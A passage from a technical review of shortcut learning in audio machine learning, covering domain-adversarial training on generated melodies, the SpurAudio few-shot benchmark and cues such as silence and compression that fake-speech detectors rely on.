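Lin and colleagues then tried to prevent the shortcut with DANN, which trains a network to discard information about which domain an input came from. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for cases where a developer has labelled data from one domain and only unlabelled data from another. A feature extractor turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. A label predictor uses the features to predict the input's label, and a domain classifier uses them to predict its domain.

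Each training step on the melodies would go like this:

1. The feature extractor processes a batch of clips.
2. The label predictor guesses each clip's key, and the domain classifier guesses its timbre.
3. Both classifiers adjust their own weights to make fewer errors.
4. The feature extractor adjusts its weights to help the label predictor and hinder the domain classifier.

The feature extractor and label predictor try to minimise

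E = L_key − λ · L_timbre

where L_key and L_timbre are the average losses of the two classifiers and λ sets how much weight to give to hiding the timbre. The domain classifier works against them by making L_timbre as small as it can. If the domain classifier cannot do better than guessing, the features contain nothing about timbre that it is able to use.

Ganin and colleagues found a simple way to do this with ordinary training software. They placed a *gradient reversal layer* between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. This layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient, the signal that travels back through the network and sets the direction in which each weight changes. The feature extractor's weights then change in the direction that makes the timbre harder to recognise.

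A small demonstration of DANN used two interlocking crescents of points as training data and a copy rotated by 35 degrees as the unlabelled second domain. An ordinary network separated the original crescents but did not fully adapt to the rotated copy, while DANN classified both correctly. The two crescents are equally common in both domains, which is not true of the biased melodies.

For the melodies, Lin and colleagues built DANN with one block of layers as the feature extractor, eight as the label predictor and two as the domain classifier. The feature extractor and label predictor together have as many parameters as the nine-block baseline. DANN still has an advantage over the baseline because its training uses labels for which clips have a sine wave and which a square wave. Lin and colleagues could also have used these labels to weight the clips and remove the correlation, but the experiment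 does not include this simpler remedy.

### What DANN gains, and why it fails at level 1.0

DANN was more accurate than the baseline when the correlation was strong but incomplete, and its scores on the neutral set stayed close to 0 or 1 at higher levels of bias. At the most extreme levels, it lost this advantage and classified every sine-wave clip as major.

The objective E explains both results. The table shows its value for four kinds of features when λ = 0.5 and timbre and key agree 90% of the time, assuming that both classifiers make the best possible use of the features. Predicting one property from the other alone then gives an average loss of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33, while guessing gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

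| Features reveal | Key loss | Timbre loss | E at 90% agreement | E at 100% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key only | 0 | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Key and timbre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Timbre only | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At 90% agreement, DANN's objective is lowest when the features reveal only the key, so minimizing it favors discarding timbre. Training an ordinary network does not favor this, because its objective contains only the key loss, which is zero in both of the first two rows.

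The reward for discarding timbre shrinks as the correlation grows. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.35 when timbre and key are unrelated, 0.16 at 90% agreement and 0.03 at 99%. At 100% it is zero, because a network that encodes the key then also encodes the timbre, and the first three rows of the table are tied. The objective doesn't favour the key, so the network can learn whichever property is easier. The network classified all the sine-wave clips as major, which shows that it kept the timbre.

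Changing λ does not help at level 1.0. The two classifiers have the same task there, so if they are equally good, their losses are equal and the objective is (1 − λ) times that loss. The network keeps whatever feature gives the label if λ is below 1, and if λ is above 1, it minimizes the objective by discarding everything that reveals the label, whether key or timbre. Lin and colleagues do not report their λ or how they chose it.

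The network's design may also have weakened the method at lower levels. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label predictor, but in the melody network the label predictor has eight blocks and the domain classifier only two. Information about timbre could therefore remain in a form that the label predictor can use but the domain classifier fails to detect.

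### A limit on hiding the timbre

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general limit on methods that make features look alike in two domains. If the labels are distributed differently in the two domains, the error rates ε₁ and ε₂ satisfy

ε₁ + ε₂ ≥ ½ (d_labels − d_features)²

The two distances compare the domains, and each ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). The bound applies when d_labels is at least d_features. In the melodies at level 1.0, all sine-wave clips are major and all square-wave clips are minor, so d_labels is 1. If DANN gave the features the same distribution in both timbres, d_features would be 0 and the two error rates would add up to at least 0.5.

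A direct calculation gives a stricter result. If the features have the same distribution in both timbres, the network predicts "major" equally often for sine and square waves. At level 1.0, that prediction is always right for one timbre and always wrong for the other, so the two error rates sum to 1 and the average accuracy is 50%. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is not always the tightest possible, and in one of their examples the bound is 0 although the errors sum to 1.

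The same reasoning applies to a partial correlation. At 90% agreement, 90% of the sine-wave clips and 10% of the square-wave clips are major. A network whose features completely hide the timbre must answer "major" equally often for both, so its in-distribution accuracy cannot exceed 60%. DANN can help only because a moderate λ lets the features keep information about the key, and therefore some information about the timbre.

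Zhao and colleagues observed a related problem with three collections of digit images that contain the digits in different proportions. In all four transfers they plotted, DANN's accuracy on the new collection rose sharply at the start of training, then gradually fell while accuracy on the training data continued to improve. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when the label distributions differ. That is too strong for the melodies, because DANN did better than ordinary training over part of the range.

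### Wave shapes that were absent from training

Lin and colleagues also tested both kinds of network on sawtooth and triangle waves, which were absent from the training data. Accuracy fell as the link between key and timbre in the training data grew stronger, but DANN did better than the baseline. This test is useful because a network could learn to treat sine and square waves alike without handling other sounds any better.

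Unexpectedly, DANN did better on the new wave shapes after training at level 0.4 than at level 0.0 or 0.1, so a moderate correlation seemed to help. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mild bias makes the reversed gradients larger, which pushes the network harder to ignore timbre. They add that the domain classifier may also act as noise that prevents overfitting.

Neither explanation is fully convincing. The domain classifier is also present at level 0.0, so noise alone cannot account for the difference. The objective's reward for hiding the timbre is slightly smaller at level 0.4 than at level 0.0, because the timbre loss of a network that predicts timbre from the key alone falls from 0.69 to 0.61. Any benefit from larger gradients would therefore have to arise during training, not from the final optimum.

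The difference may also be due to chance. The DANN results are averages of three runs, compared with five for the baseline. The shaded bands on the graphs show one standard deviation either side of the mean, but a 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 2.5 standard deviations each way with three runs and about 1.2 with five. The bands therefore make the DANN averages look more precise than they are.

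### Is the generator free of hidden biases?

The published algorithm for Synthia's Melody appears to contain two regularities that its writers did not intend. Lin and colleagues describe the melodies as "free of unobserved biases" because a script creates everything in them. Using a script does avoid the effects of microphones, rooms and background noise, but it can still introduce unintended regularities.

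The first is a link between chord types and labels. Augmented triads occur only in minor keys, so any clip containing one is minor. Three-chord clips never contain one, because step 3 fills all three places with the first, fourth and fifth triads. For longer clips, the random draws imply that 22% of minor clips with four chords contain an augmented triad, rising to 59% of those with seven. Across all lengths, about 34% of minor clips contain one. A rule that labels clips "minor" if they contain an augmented triad and "major" otherwise would be right on every major clip and 34% of minor ones, for an accuracy of 67%.

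Adding other chords would improve this rule. Three-chord clips contain two minor triads if the key is minor and none if it is major. In longer clips with seventh chords, the chord on the second note of the scale has a pattern of gaps between notes that occurs only in major keys, and the chord on the seventh note has a pattern that occurs only in minor keys. A network could therefore learn a set of chord types without identifying the home note or the full scale.

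This is an inference from the chord lists, and no experiment has tested whether the networks use such a rule. The rule would not explain the drops in accuracy, because the link between chords and labels is the same in training and in all three test sets. But the possibility of such a rule makes high accuracy on these melodies weaker evidence of key recognition than it seems. A rule based on augmented triads would not help with a minor-key song that has none, even though some people would count chord types as a legitimate part of hearing a key. An easy test would be to remove the augmented triad from the generator's minor list and measure accuracy again.

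The second regularity concerns loudness. Lin and colleagues give all four wave shapes the same peak amplitude in their illustration, and a square wave carries twice the power of a sine wave with the same peak. They do not mention rescaling the clips. Unless the script does so, the square-wave versions are also louder, and the timbre shortcut could partly be a loudness shortcut. The network would still be relying on a cue instead of the key, but a fix aimed at wave shape might not remove that reliance.

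### SynTone and other generated audio

A simpler dataset shows that full control over the variables does not prevent this kind of problem. In *Learning Disentangled Audio Representations through Controlled Synthesis*, Brima, Krumnack and colleagues (2024) built SynTone from 32,000 one-second tones. It contains every combination of four wave shapes, 20 amplitudes and 400 frequencies from 440 to 8,000 Hz, so none of the three properties predicts another. They used it to test whether networks that compress sounds store each property in a separate part of the compressed code. The results depended on the measure, with a plain variational autoencoder doing best at concentrating each property in few code values and a variant, Factor-VAE, doing best at keeping the properties from affecting one another.

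Like the melodies, SynTone uses 16,000 samples per second, which can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz. The first harmonic that distinguishes a square or triangle wave from a sine is at three times the fundamental frequency. For tones above about 2,700 Hz, that harmonic exceeds the limit, so it either disappears or turns into a false lower tone. The same wave shape label can therefore refer to different harmonic content at different frequencies, although the table of settings looks balanced. The melodies largely avoid this problem because their fundamental frequencies stay below about 523 Hz, which keeps the most important harmonics under the limit.

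*Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* (2024) introduces SynTheory, seven datasets that each isolate one concept from music theory. For each pitch-related concept, SynTheory plays the same notes on 92 instruments to keep timbre from helping a model identify the concept. Synthia's Melody instead links timbre to the label on purpose to test whether a network will use it. The SynTheory paper also cautions that generated data cannot replace real music.

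Lin and colleagues presented their generator in a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023 and published the peer-reviewed version at ICASSP, a signal-processing conference, in 2024. By June 2026, the Scopus database listed one citation of the paper, and other groups appear to have published no experiments with the generator. The findings therefore depend on one network design and one pair of linked wave shapes. The options for rising and falling loudness, which would allow a second cue in the same melodies, remain untested.

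## SpurAudio: real sounds mixed with chosen backgrounds

*SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) tests whether networks rely on background cues in recorded sound, which experiments on scripted melodies cannot show. It mixes recordings of events, such as coughs, crows and chainsaws, with recordings of background sounds, such as rain or a vacuum cleaner. As in Waterbirds, both parts are real and only the pairing is artificial. The event is the intended feature and the background is the cue.

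### Learning a class from a few examples

SpurAudio tests *few-shot classification*, where a model has to recognise new classes from a handful of labelled examples. In each test task, called an *episode*, the model receives a *support set* of labelled clips and has to label a set of *query* clips. Each episode has five classes, so guessing would score 20%. Each class has one support clip (1-shot) or five (5-shot), plus ten query clips. The event classes in the test episodes do not occur in the training data, but the backgrounds do.

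A common method is the *prototype classifier*. An encoder network turns each clip into a list of numbers, its feature vector. The classifier averages the feature vectors of each class's support clips to get a prototype, then gives each query clip the label of the prototype nearest to its feature vector.

With so few examples, a shortcut can be hard to rule out. If all five coughs in a support set have a vacuum cleaner in the background, the labels do not show which of the two sounds defines the class.

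*MetaCoCo* is an earlier benchmark that tests few-shot classifiers for the same problem in images. In a photograph, a bird hides the scenery behind it, so most pixels belong to one or the other. In a recording, the event and background add together in every value of the signal, so cropping cannot separate a cough from the noise of a nearby vacuum cleaner.

Wang, Bryan and colleagues (2021) had already mixed sound events for few-shot tests in *FSD-MIX-CLIPS*. They controlled how many events overlapped and how loud the events were relative to Brownian noise, a low rumble. Because they used the same kind of noise behind every class, it could interfere with the events but not reveal the label.

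### How the clips are made

The recordings come from five public datasets: ESC-50, UrbanSound8K, VocalSound, WildDESED and USM. Two annotators divided the sounds into events and backgrounds and gave each of 38 event classes four backgrounds. Crows, for example, appear with an aeroplane, footsteps, a thunderstorm or rain. Twenty-five classes are for training, five for validation and eight for testing.

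A program brings each recording to five seconds and adds the two together:

x_mix(t) = x_event(t) + α · 10^((L_event − L_background − 8)/20) · x_background(t)

L is the loudness of each recording in decibels, on a scale adjusted to human hearing. When α is 1, the background ends up 8 dB quieter than the event. If the two recordings start out equally loud, this means multiplying the background by about 0.4.

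The program produced 50,116 mixtures. Annotators gave each one four ratings from 1 to 5, for whether the background sounded too similar to the event, drowned it out, was inaudible or introduced another sound. Discarding mixtures with an average below 4 left 16,378, about a third. If the average was taken across the four ratings, a clip with an unwanted siren could still pass with three 5s and a 1. But the filter tends to keep clips in which a person can easily hear the event, so inaudible events are unlikely to explain the models' errors.

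### Matched and mismatched episodes

In a *matched* episode, the support and query clips of each class have the same background pairings. In a *mismatched* episode, the event classes stay the same but the queries have different backgrounds. For example, the support set might have a pig with church bells and the query a pig with a siren.

Some of the new backgrounds also accompany other classes in the support set. Suppose the support set pairs crows with thunder and coughs with a vacuum cleaner, and a query contains a cough with thunder. A classifier that relies on the background will predict "crow", so it will always be wrong on such queries. If the query's background were new to the episode, the same classifier would have to guess and would be right 20% of the time. A reused background therefore works like the anti-bias test set in the melody experiments, while one new to the episode works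 more like the neutral set.

The standard episodes can contain both kinds. Crackling fire shares all four of its backgrounds with other test classes, but pigs share only rain. In a harder version, all eight test classes take their backgrounds from a pool of five, and rain and car horns accompany every class. Accuracy fell further in this version, as one would expect if the backgrounds were misleading the classifiers. But the mixtures also changed. Coughs, for example, now appear with a crying baby or a car horn instead of wind or water drops, and some of the extra drop in accuracy may come from backgrounds that drown out the event more.

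Abu Ayoub and colleagues also tested queries with no background, using support sets from matched episodes. Accuracy was higher than in mismatched episodes but lower than in matched ones. If backgrounds only made events harder to hear, removing them should have raised accuracy above the matched level, so the classifiers had probably been using the backgrounds. The test is not conclusive, because a clean query differs from any support clip with a background.

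### How far accuracy falls

The table shows 5-shot accuracy for two networks trained on SpurAudio and for CLAP, a pretrained encoder. CLAP learned to give recordings and their written descriptions similar vectors. Abu Ayoub and colleagues left its weights unchanged and varied only the classifier that uses its vectors. The Baseline++ classifier compares vectors by direction, regardless of length.

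| Encoder | Classifier | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv64 (four layers) | Prototype | 71.94 ± 3.17 | 61.17 ± 1.82 | 10.77 |
| Conv64 | Baseline++ | 65.20 ± 2.46 | 59.23 ± 2.43 | 5.97 |
| ResNet12 | Prototype | 79.34 ± 1.15 | 68.89 ± 0.79 | 10.45 |
| ResNet12 | Baseline++ | 76.18 ± 1.12 | 64.97 ± 2.63 | 11.21 |
| CLAP | Prototype | 95.30 ± 0.26 | 86.98 ± 0.54 | 8.32 |
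| CLAP | Baseline++ | 95.32 ± 0.26 | 86.61 ± 0.56 | 8.71 |
| CLAP | Proto-LP | 97.43 ± 0.25 | 95.68 ± 0.44 | 1.75 |

For Conv64 and ResNet12, the ± values are standard deviations over three training runs. The prototype classifier's drop of 10.77 points on Conv64 is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For CLAP, the ± values are probably the uncertainty of an average over 1,000 test episodes, since a frozen encoder does not vary between runs. These episodes all use the same eight event classes, which allow only 56 different sets of five. The small error bars are therefore weak evidence of how CLAP would do on other sounds.

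With the prototype classifier, mismatched backgrounds raise CLAP's error rate from 4.7% to 13.0% and that of Conv64, the small network, from 28.1% to 38.8%. CLAP, the better encoder, makes far fewer errors but still depends on the background, and its error rate rises by a larger factor.

In the 5-shot tests, every method lost accuracy in mismatched episodes. Abu Ayoub and colleagues claim this holds for every number of support clips, but in the 1-shot test on Conv64, three of the 26 methods did slightly better on mismatched episodes, by margins within the noise. The prototype classifier lost 2.30 points in that 1-shot test, compared with 10.77 in the 5-shot test.

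They suggest that extra support clips reinforce the reliance on background. Another possible reason is that a single support clip contains only one of a class's backgrounds. If matched queries can have any of the others, the background often won't help even in a matched episode.

### What Proto-LP does differently

Proto-LP is *transductive*, so it classifies all the queries in an episode together. It links clips with similar vectors, passes labels from the support clips to nearby queries and on to their neighbours, and updates the prototypes as it goes. A cough mixed with thunder may be far from the coughs in the support set but close to another query that contains a cough, and it can get the right label from that query.

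Proto-LP and two other transductive classifiers, BD-CSPN and ECPE, shrink the drop, but generally by less than the order of magnitude that Abu Ayoub and colleagues report. On CLAP, Proto-LP's drop is 1.75 points, a little over a fifth of the prototype classifier's 8.32. BD-CSPN's drop is about a third of the prototype classifier's, and ECPE's is nearly half. Across the four large encoders in the main comparison, Proto-LP reduces the drop by a factor of about three to six. The reduction is close to tenfold only in comparison with Hela-VFA, the classifier with the largest drops.

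The benefit also depends on the encoder. On PaSST, Proto-LP lost 5.72 points and the prototype classifier lost 5.31. On wav2vec 2.0, a speech encoder, they lost 11.14 and 11.64. Even in matched episodes, the prototype classifier scored only 61% and 51% on these encoders, so similar vectors often belong to different classes and Proto-LP will spread many wrong labels. Processing queries together is not enough on its own, since BPA, another transductive method, lost 9.49 points on CLAP.

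Proto-LP is also harder to use in practice. In these tests it received 50 queries at once, ten from each class, but a system that has to identify each sound as it arrives would not have such a batch.

### Does the background change length or direction?

Abu Ayoub and colleagues explain the drops by how a background changes the feature vectors. They compared clean and mixed clips in 15 versions of Conv64, each trained with a different method. In the version trained with the prototype classifier, adding a background shortened the average vector from 83 to 59 but hardly changed its direction. The cosine similarity to the average clean vector for the class, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, fell from 0.938 to 0.928. They conclude that classifiers based on straight-line distance misclassify the shorter vectors, while those that use only direction are more robust.

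The formula for distance shows a gap in this argument. For a query *q* and a prototype *p* separated by an angle θ,

distance² = |q|² + |p|² − 2·|q|·|p|·cos θ

The term |q|² is the same for every class, so shortening a query can change which prototype is nearest only if the prototypes differ in length. For example, suppose the correct prototype has length 80 and cosine 0.93 with the query, and a wrong one has length 60 and cosine 0.90. At length 80, the query is nearer the correct prototype, but at length 55 it is nearer the wrong one. If both prototypes had length 80, the correct one would be nearer at either query length.

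The measurements also compare clean clips with mixed clips, but the drop in accuracy is between two kinds of episode that both use only mixed clips. Vector length could explain that drop only if some backgrounds shortened vectors more than others, and the published averages do not show whether they do.

On Conv64, accuracy drops by 5.97 points for Baseline++, which ignores length, and by 12.65 points for Baseline, a similar method that uses it. A much smaller drop for Baseline++ would be expected if length were the main problem, but Baseline++ loses less mainly because it starts from a lower score. Baseline is still more accurate in mismatched episodes, at 63.14% against 59.23%.

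Baseline++ loses this advantage on deeper networks, where its drops are slightly larger than the prototype classifier's on both ResNet12 and CLAP. Abu Ayoub and colleagues accept that the background also affects direction in ResNet12. They still attribute the drops on large pretrained encoders to length, but their own Baseline++ results on CLAP contradict this.

Acevedo, Rocamora and Fuentes (2025), in *Domain Adaptation Method and Modality Gap Impact in Audio-Text Models*, provide independent evidence that direction matters. They mixed events from UrbanSound8K with recordings of places such as parks and shopping malls. CLAP then assigned each mixture to the class whose written description had the highest cosine similarity to it, a measure that ignores vector length. With the background 6 dB below the event, accuracy fell from 73.1% to between 55.6% and 61.1%, depending on the place. With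 street traffic in the background, CLAP confused events with sirens, idling engines and car horns, so the background had moved the vectors towards particular classes.

The average cosine distance between sounds and descriptions rose only from 0.73 to 0.76 in that experiment. Accuracy can therefore fall a lot even when the average direction changes little. Abu Ayoub and colleagues call a change of up to 0.025 in cosine similarity negligible, but whether it is negligible depends on how close the nearest wrong class is, which they do not report.

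### Loudness is not correlation

Abu Ayoub and colleagues also varied α in the mixing formula and found that the drop grew as α increased. They call α the "spurious-correlation strength", but it only sets how loud the background is, not which backgrounds accompany which events. Doubling α raises the background from 8 dB below the event to about 2 dB below, and halving α lowers it to about 14 dB below.

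Suppose a support set contains five crows, all with rain, and five coughs, all with a vacuum cleaner. Every clip with rain is then a crow, however loud the rain is. Weakening the correlation would require changing the pairings. If three of the crows and two of the coughs had rain behind them, only 60% of the clips with rain would be crows, even at the same volume.

In the terms of Hermann and colleagues, α changes the cue's availability but not its predictivity. Synthia's Melody changes predictivity by varying the proportion of biased clips. The result for α therefore shows that mismatched backgrounds do more harm when they are louder, but not how often a background must accompany an event before a classifier relies on it.

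A louder background also makes the event harder to hear. This happens in matched episodes too, but the background helps identify the class only in matched episodes. The drop could therefore grow both because the cue is easier to detect and because the event is harder to detect. Keeping the background 8 dB below the event and varying only the pairings would isolate the effect of correlation.

### Have the pretrained encoders heard these sounds before?

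In few-shot classification, the test classes are supposed to be new to the model, but a pretrained encoder may already have been trained on them. Abu Ayoub and colleagues say the encoders' training data cover SpurAudio's classes. The exact recordings may also overlap. *Large-scale Contrastive Language-Audio Pretraining with Feature Fusion and Keyword-to-Caption Augmentation* (2022), which introduced this version of CLAP, lists recordings that appear in both its training and test data. About 630 of the 2,000 clips in ESC-50 and 1,200 of the 8,732 in UrbanSound8K are also in FSD50K, one of CLAP's training sources.

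The problem is likely to persist in newer models. *SonicCaps* (2026) warns that an overlap with ESC-50 may inflate the scores of both its own CLAP models and the baselines, and adds a test on separate data. *LAION-Audio-XL* (Wijngaard, Förster and colleagues, 2026) collects 1.48 billion audio samples for training such encoders, some of them from academic datasets.

Earlier exposure makes CLAP's 95.30% weak evidence that it can learn unfamiliar sounds from five examples. The finding that background matters still holds. If CLAP was trained on many coughs and still loses eight points when the background changes, familiarity with the event is not enough protection. Proto-LP's result is harder to interpret because the method works best when each class forms a tight cluster, and earlier exposure may have helped create those clusters.

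### Do the mixtures resemble real recordings?

The choice of 8 dB is based on *Characteristics of Real-World Signal-to-noise Ratios and Speech Listening Situations of Older Adults* (Wu, Stangl and colleagues, 2018). Abu Ayoub and colleagues cite it as showing that speech is mostly 2 to 14 dB louder than its background, with averages of 7 to 8 dB in noisy settings. But Wu and colleagues studied older adults with hearing loss who were listening to speech, whereas a chainsaw may be much louder than the rain around it and a turning page much quieter than a thunderstorm. 8 dB is still a reasonable choice for a test, and it lies within the 6 to 10 dB range that Acevedo and colleagues used.

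As a second check, Abu Ayoub and colleagues compared their clips with FSD50K, a set of about 51,000 sound clips from the website Freesound. They used CLAP to turn both sets into vectors and compared the average vector for each class. The cosine similarity was 0.92 for crows and 0.88 for frogs, but only about 0.56 for laughter and sighs. They also measured the distance between the full distributions, which averaged 0.19 (0 means identical). They give no reference value, such as the distance between two random halves of FSD50K, so it is hard to tell whether 0.19 is small.

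The two sets being compared are also not independent, because ESC-50 supplies some of SpurAudio's recordings and shares hundreds of clips with FSD50K. *A sound description* (2024) notes that the CLAP models it tested were trained on files from FSD50K, so CLAP may represent both sets similarly because it was trained on some of the recordings. Averaging the vectors for a class also hides how each event combines with its background, which is the artificial part of SpurAudio. The comparison is therefore better evidence that SpurAudio's crows sound like real crows than that its mixtures sound like real scenes.

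Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that a considerable share of FSD50K clips have several sources or background interference. A stronger check would compare individual clips in which two real sounds overlap with SpurAudio mixtures of the same two sounds.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that their mixtures leave out room effects, differences in recording conditions and spatial cues. A cough and a blender recorded in a real kitchen share the room's echoes and a microphone, while a mixture combines recordings from two rooms and two microphones. Many of SpurAudio's backgrounds are also distinct events, such as breaking glass or a knock at the door, rather than the continuous sound of a place.

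Acevedo and colleagues tested whether a correction for background sound in mixtures also worked on real recordings. They measured how similar a sample of the background alone was to each class, then subtracted part of that score before classifying the full clip. This raised accuracy on their mixtures for every type of background, and it raised accuracy on street and household recordings with natural overlaps from 32.4% to 42.4%. A version that used a written description of the background also helped on the mixtures, but it scored 32.3% on the real recordings, no better than without the correction.

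## Altered speech recordings: what fake-speech detectors rely on

A fake-speech detector estimates whether a person or a machine produced the speech in a recording. Systems that identify people by voice need such detectors because a synthetic copy of a customer's voice could pass as the customer. Detectors are meant to rely on traces that synthesis leaves in the sound. Fake-speech datasets also contain other cues that got in by accident, unlike the backgrounds that researchers deliberately added in SpurAudio. Researchers alter the recordings to find out whether detectors use these accidental cues.

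Most of this work uses datasets from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. ASVspoof 2019 has a *logical access* part, with speech from text-to-speech and voice-conversion systems, and a *physical access* part, with simulated replays of genuine recordings. The logical access training set has 2,580 human recordings and 22,800 synthetic ones. Six synthesis methods produced the training fakes and thirteen produced the test fakes.

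A detector gives each recording a score, and the usual performance measure is the *equal error rate*. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of human recordings the detector rejects equals the share of fakes it accepts. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate near 100% means the detector ranks the two classes in the wrong order.

### Silence as a cue

Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, found a cue in the physical access data while comparing networks. A convolutional network that used the first four seconds of each recording had an error rate of 10.77%, while the same design had 5.98% with the last four seconds. Among the recordings that the better network classified with confidence, the replayed ones tended to end with more silence.

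They then removed this silence in training, in testing or in both. The table shows the equal error rate of the network and of two simpler detectors based on Gaussian mixture models (GMMs), which compare how probable a sound is under each class.

| Silence at the end | Network (%) | First GMM (%) | Second GMM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 5.98 | 9.18 | 10.06 |
| Removed in testing only | 19.80 | 13.27 | 15.59 |
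| Removed in training only | 11.20 | 54.76 | 57.98 |
| Removed in both | 12.85 | 41.09 | 58.71 |

Removing the silence from the test recordings more than tripled the network's error rate. About half of that increase remains when the network also trains without the silence, which suggests that the task is harder without this cue. The other half goes away, which suggests that the network had learned less about replayed speech because the silence was available.

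The GMM results are harder to explain. The first GMM had an error rate of 13.27% on recordings without the silence when it was trained on recordings with the silence, but 41.09% when it was trained on recordings without it. Chettri and colleagues suggest that genuine and replayed speech look alike to these models once the silence is gone. That would apply equally to both results, so it doesn't explain the difference.

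Shim, Sahidullah and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Silence* that silence matters in the logical access data too. They used a light version of AASIST, a neural network that takes the raw waveform as input, and cut out all silences longer than 50 milliseconds. The error rate rose from 1.39% to 25.14% when they trimmed only the test recordings, and to 18.65% when they trimmed the training recordings as well.

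Some of that rise may not come from a shortcut. The trimming program identified speech by its energy, so it may have removed quiet consonants along with the silence. It also removed pauses within sentences, and unnatural pauses are arguably real evidence of synthesis. Whether pauses count as a shortcut or as part of the intended feature depends on whether future synthesis systems will also pause unnaturally.

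### Tying a distortion to the label

To find out which other properties a detector could use, Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, created the link with the label themselves. They processed the logical access recordings in one of five ways:

- MP3 compression at a random quality
- white noise at a random level
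- a random change of loudness
- replacing a random share of the non-speech parts with digital silence
- μ-law encoding, a simple compression method that adds small rounding errors

In training, they processed every recording of one class and none of the other. In testing, they processed either the same class or the other one. Each cell in the table gives two error rates, one for training with processed human speech and one for training with processed synthetic speech.

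| Processing | GMM, same link (%) | GMM, reversed (%) | AASIST, same link (%) | AASIST, reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 94.00 / 99.93 |
| White noise | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.98 / 99.98 |
| Loudness | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 | 1.60 / 0.66 | 20.66 / 23.86 |
| Non-speech | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 | 1.06 / 0.38 | 3.52 / 35.67 |
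| μ-law | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 48.54 / 41.98 |

Without any processing, the GMM had an error rate of 7.92% and AASIST 1.39%. (Shim and colleagues also tested a third detector, but its published error rates are identical to AASIST's in every row, which is probably a copying error.)

When the cue was MP3 compression or noise, both detectors went from classifying almost every recording correctly to classifying almost every one incorrectly. Noise also hides traces of synthesis, but that alone would push the error rate towards 50%, not 100%. The effect of a cue also depends on the detector. Loudness affected AASIST but hardly affected the GMM.

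Shim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the scores, to separate the effect of the distortion from the effect of the true class:

score = μ + d·y + β_human·Δ_human + β_synthetic·Δ_synthetic + error

Here y is 1 for human speech and 0 for synthetic speech. Δ_human is 0 if the test recording had the same treatment as the human training recordings and 1 otherwise, and Δ_synthetic is defined the same way for the synthetic training recordings. With β_synthetic set to β* and β_human to −β*, the average gap between human and synthetic scores is d + 2β* when the link stays the same and d − 2β* when it reverses.

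For the GMM with noise, d is 0.120 and β* is 0.533, so the gap falls from about 1.19 to −0.95. The distortion contributes almost nine times as much as the true class. For loudness, the gap is about 0.81 in both cases. A single β* obscures some differences, such as that between 3.52% and 35.67% in AASIST's non-speech results.

The experiment's main limitation is that the processing was applied to every recording in one class and none in the other, as at the highest bias level in Synthia's Melody, so nothing in training discouraged the shortcut. The results show that detectors can use these distortions, but not how strong an accidental correlation has to be before they start to.

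### Mild links and matched distortions

*Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes* (Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's earlier work with tests that apply the same distortion to both classes. This helps separate a shortcut from ordinary sensitivity to poor sound. The group also trained AASIST with RawBoost, which adds random noise and filtering to the training recordings.

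| Processing | Both classes, in testing only (%) | Reversed link (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 | 3.71 | 35.96 / 36.03 |
| White noise | 14.71 | 99.82 / 99.95 |
| Loudness | 2.31 | 7.79 / 9.88 |
| Non-speech | 1.62 | 1.90 / 27.06 |
| μ-law | 1.78 | 2.26 / 1.64 |

Unfamiliar noise on both classes raised the error rate to 14.71%, far less than the reversed link did. RawBoost seems to have weakened the MP3 shortcut and almost eliminated the μ-law one, but it did not help against white noise.

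Sahidullah and colleagues also varied the share of processed recordings in each class, but only in the test data. To save computing time, they trained only with all or none of the recordings in a class processed. Changing the share in the test data mostly changes how many recordings of each kind enter the average, because the detector gives each recording the same score as before. The gradual changes in error rate therefore don't show how the strength of the link between processing and class in training affects the detector. Testing that would require a series of training sets like the ones for the melodies.

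For the unaltered logical access data, Sahidullah and colleagues instead estimated how strongly each recording's share of non-speech indicated human speech, then tested whether that estimate predicted the detector's score within each class. If a detector relied on non-speech, its score should rise with the estimate in both classes. For AASIST, the coefficient was 3.89 for human speech but −1.49 for synthetic speech, and the GMM showed the same pattern. They read the large coefficients as a sign that non-speech strongly influenced the scores, but the negative ones don't fit a simple preference for human-like silence.

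They applied the same kind of regression to speaker verification, where a system decides whether two clips have the same speaker. Their system's error rate was 0.11% when each same-speaker pair came from a single recording and the different-speaker pairs differed in gender and country. The error rate was 2.63% when each same-speaker pair came from different recordings and the different-speaker pairs shared gender and country. The network was the same in both cases, so the choice of test pairs alone changed the error rate by a factor of 24.

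### A graph for telling shortcuts from domain shift

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to define when a drop in performance is due to a shortcut. Their causal graph starts with the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. The mechanism determines the label and leaves two kinds of mark on the recording:

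- *Synthesis traces* (Z) are inherent in the method, such as irregularities in the phase of the sound wave.
- *Pipeline artefacts* (C_d) come from incidental choices, such as how much silence a system leaves around the speech.

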